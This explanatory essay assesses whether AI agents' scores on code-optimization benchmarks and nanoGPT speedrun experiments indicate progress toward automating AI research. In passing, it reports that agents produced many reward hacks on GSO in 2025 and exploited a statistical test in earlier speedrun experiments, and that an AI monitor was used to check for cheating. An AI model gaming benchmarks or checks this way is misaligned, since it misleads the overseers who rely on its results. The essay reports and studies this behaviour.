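When Chen and colleagues limited how much one bad task could count, the top four submissions ranked in the same order as on GSO: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The median ratio was 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, and 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.6. The older model beat the expert on 38 tasks and the newer one on 258. The rise on GSO therefore also appears on a separate set of tasks, although SWE-fficiency times only the script the agent sees and is easier to game.

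## What the scores say about automating AI research

AI companies depend on experiments to find better ways of training models, and each experiment uses expensive chips. If an agent makes the training code twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Faster code for serving models (running them for users) also frees up chips for research. An agent that is good at optimization could therefore speed up AI research without contributing any research ideas.

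OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of agents, lists computing power among the limits on research and says this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Code optimization also suits automation because a computer can measure speed. A company can set fifty agents to work on the same slow function, time every patch, and keep the fastest correct one. A low success rate per attempt is then less of a problem. But making eight attempts at each GSO task raised the success rate of early 2025 agents from under 4% to only a little over 12%, because they tended to fail on the same tasks each time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 4% chance of success, eight attempts would solve $1-0.96^8$, or about 28%, of the tasks.

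Shetty and colleagues link GSO only loosely to AI research. They mention hopes of automating AI research when discussing two benchmarks for kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips, but they present GSO as a test of optimization across many kinds of software.

### Objections to the argument

Only 13 of GSO's 102 tasks come from machine learning repositories, and most come from numpy and pandas. The standard machine has no GPUs, so GSO doesn't test whether an agent can write faster GPU kernels or reduce the time that GPUs spend waiting for each other. Some of the skills GSO tests probably carry over to that work, since both involve measuring a program, finding the bottleneck and rewriting low-level code.

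GSO also selects tasks where a large speed-up is known to exist, because an expert found one. Specialists have already worked for years on the training code at a leading AI company, so an agent may find much less left to improve.

A GSO agent starts with a test that runs the slow operation, so it has to find the cause but doesn't have to notice the problem. In a company, someone has to see that a system has slowed down and decide whether fixing it is worth the effort. Agents now do some of this work too. In *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates*, Martin Spier, who leads work on ChatGPT's performance at OpenAI, describes agents that run all the time, profile the software, catch changes that slow it down, and keep optimizing it. OpenAI's use of agents for this job doesn't show that they match its engineers.

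Choosing what to study is further from what GSO measures. A GSO task has a fixed goal and a numerical measure of progress, while a researcher often has to decide which question deserves an experiment. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its coding agents' output in August 2026, although use of agents had grown in every category of research work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

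Finally, faster code helps only the part of the work that uses it. If a piece of code takes up a fraction $f$ of a run, and an agent makes it $s$ times as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law. Suppose the code takes up 30% of a training run and the agent makes it 2.43 times as fast, which is roughly what a typical expert patch in GSO achieves. The whole run then becomes

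$$\frac{1}{0.70+0.30/2.43}\approx 1.21$$

times as fast, so 100 hours of training shrink to about 82. Even if the agent cut that code's running time to zero, the run would still take 70 hours. And if training runs account for half of a project's total time, with the rest going to planning, programming and reading results, the 1.21 becomes about 1.10 for the project.

By the same formula, agents would have a larger effect if they sped up more of the run. An agent that made every part 2.43 times as fast would make the whole run 2.43 times as fast. Companies rarely have enough specialists to optimize everything, so cheap agents could help most with code that no specialist has had time to work on.

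### Training a small model faster

The nanoGPT speedrun is a closer test of AI research than GSO. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible. Contributors build on each other's records, so an agent that enters late has to improve code that people have already optimized many times. METR (2026) argues that such contests are useful evidence because researchers can compare agents with human progress over time.

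In July 2026, METR (2026) reported on six long agent runs that started from the contest's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. To compare the agents with people, METR first estimated, from interviews with two frequent contributors, that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then looked for the expenditure horizon, its term for the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person.

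The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, though the runs cost more than $10,000 in total. At METR's estimated price of human work, $3,000 buys an improvement of only about 1.2%. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain. METR also says its setup probably wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a more efficient setup would have led to much larger speed-ups.

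GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR retested their final code, it was no faster than the code they had started with. The apparent gains were random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. This agrees with GSO, where GPT-5 solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 40%.

METR's explanation for the agents' diminishing returns also fits GSO. If an agent can find only certain kinds of optimization, it finds those early, and running it again mostly produces the same ones. People start more slowly but keep finding improvements for longer.

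### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a larger experiment on another track of the contest, which counts training steps (updates of the model's parameters) instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs with 18 models. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips and no internet access, and some runs lasted more than a week.

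The agents started from a training method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. For each model, Prime Intellect reports how much of this 690-step gap its best run closed. The table gives selected results, with the 24-hour shares worked out from the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Days to final result |
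|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Claude Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, long after a test with GSO's three-hour limit would have ended. Extra time doesn't fully explain its result, though, because after 24 hours it had already closed five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5 had in the same time.

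GPT-5.5 did much better in an earlier experiment with far more computing power. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. Together they used about 14,000 hours of H200 time over two weeks. GPT-5.5's best run in August had about 210 hours available. The rules also differed, so the extra computing power may not explain the whole difference.

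The August results are noisy. Two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours, or about eight percentage points of the gap. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one, so the results reflect what a model can do with a few tries rather than its average performance.

To set a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points and reach the target on average. Prime Intellect added rules like these because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the statistical test. This time, an AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of checks, whereas agents produced many reward hacks on GSO in 2025.

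This experiment tests more of the research process than GSO does. A GSO agent can usually tell within minutes whether a change made the code faster, but a speedrun agent gets noisy results and has to decide which ones to trust and what to try next. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record for its run by returning to a setting it had tuned earlier.

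None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published techniques. No run in August matched the human record. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of novelty is a limit of the models or a product of the contest. Fewer steps don't always make a run faster, since a more complicated step can take longer.

### Twelve hours on scientific code

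Agents did far better against experts in a test of scientific programming in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert's solution on 86 of 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each agent started with a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it, with development data to check its progress. Hidden test cases then determined the score.

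The setup resembles GSO's, with existing code, an expert to beat and hidden tests. But 86% can't be compared directly with the 44% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored on GSO. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, the time limit was four times as long, and a program could score higher by giving better results as well as running faster.

Each agent had only one run per task, so the high scores can't come from picking the best of many runs. But within the 12-hour limit, an agent could try an idea, check it on the development data, and try again. Being able to iterate probably matters more than the time limit. PerfAgent doubled GPT-5.1's hack-adjusted score on GSO with a similar loop, so a GSO score from one ordinary attempt is lower than what a company could get from the same model with a good scaffold and several tries.

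People can also work with the agent, which GSO doesn't allow. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the speed that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold difference. Opus 4.6 had solved 41% of GSO's tasks, so better models still helped well past that level.

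### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, covers the tasks that its researchers actually give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
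| Work that takes a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Work that takes a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Work that takes a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August–October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | August–October 2026 | 25% |

The last row covers the work most relevant to the argument from GSO, and agents did poorly at it. Serving code has to be correct and fast on large numbers of chips, so the low figure fits GSO's finding that agents struggle with low-level systems code. The comparison is loose, because these tasks include more than optimization and may be longer or harder than the monitoring tasks.

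OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. If researchers now delegate harder work, the figures understate the models' progress. An agent that needs help can still save a researcher time. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

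Outside the AI companies, a patch is useful only if a project's maintainers accept it. METR thinks that only about 70% of contributions from even the best models in its speedrun experiment would meet the maintainer's standards. GSO doesn't include a maintainer review, so a patch can pass all its tests and still be too hard to maintain to justify the speed it adds.

### Was the low score a warning or a distraction?

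GSO's low scores in 2025 reflected real weaknesses in the agents, which avoided compiled code, misjudged what was slow and stopped at the first small gain. The same weaknesses would hold back an agent working on AI training code. GPT-5 also did badly on METR's speedrun, which supports this. The 25% success rate on serving code suggests that some of these weaknesses remained in late 2026.

The low launch score was nearly useless as a forecast, though. The best GSO score rose from under 5% to 41% in about nine months. Anyone who concluded from the launch result that agents were many years away from expert optimization would have been badly wrong.

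The score was also a poor guide to how much agents were helping with research, because agents can help in many ways that GSO doesn't test. OpenAI's researchers use them to watch training runs and fix problems with experiments. Several teams there had held regular sessions to help colleagues with such problems, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions.

A high score would be equally weak evidence that agents can automate research. Claude Fable 5 came close to the human speedrun record by carefully combining known ideas, and a company could gain a lot from thousands of agents doing the same. But models failed at designing evaluations for METR, a different kind of task in which good attempts can't be told from bad ones by timing them.

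AI's overall effect on a company's research is harder to establish. Newsroom America reports that METR thinks AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.
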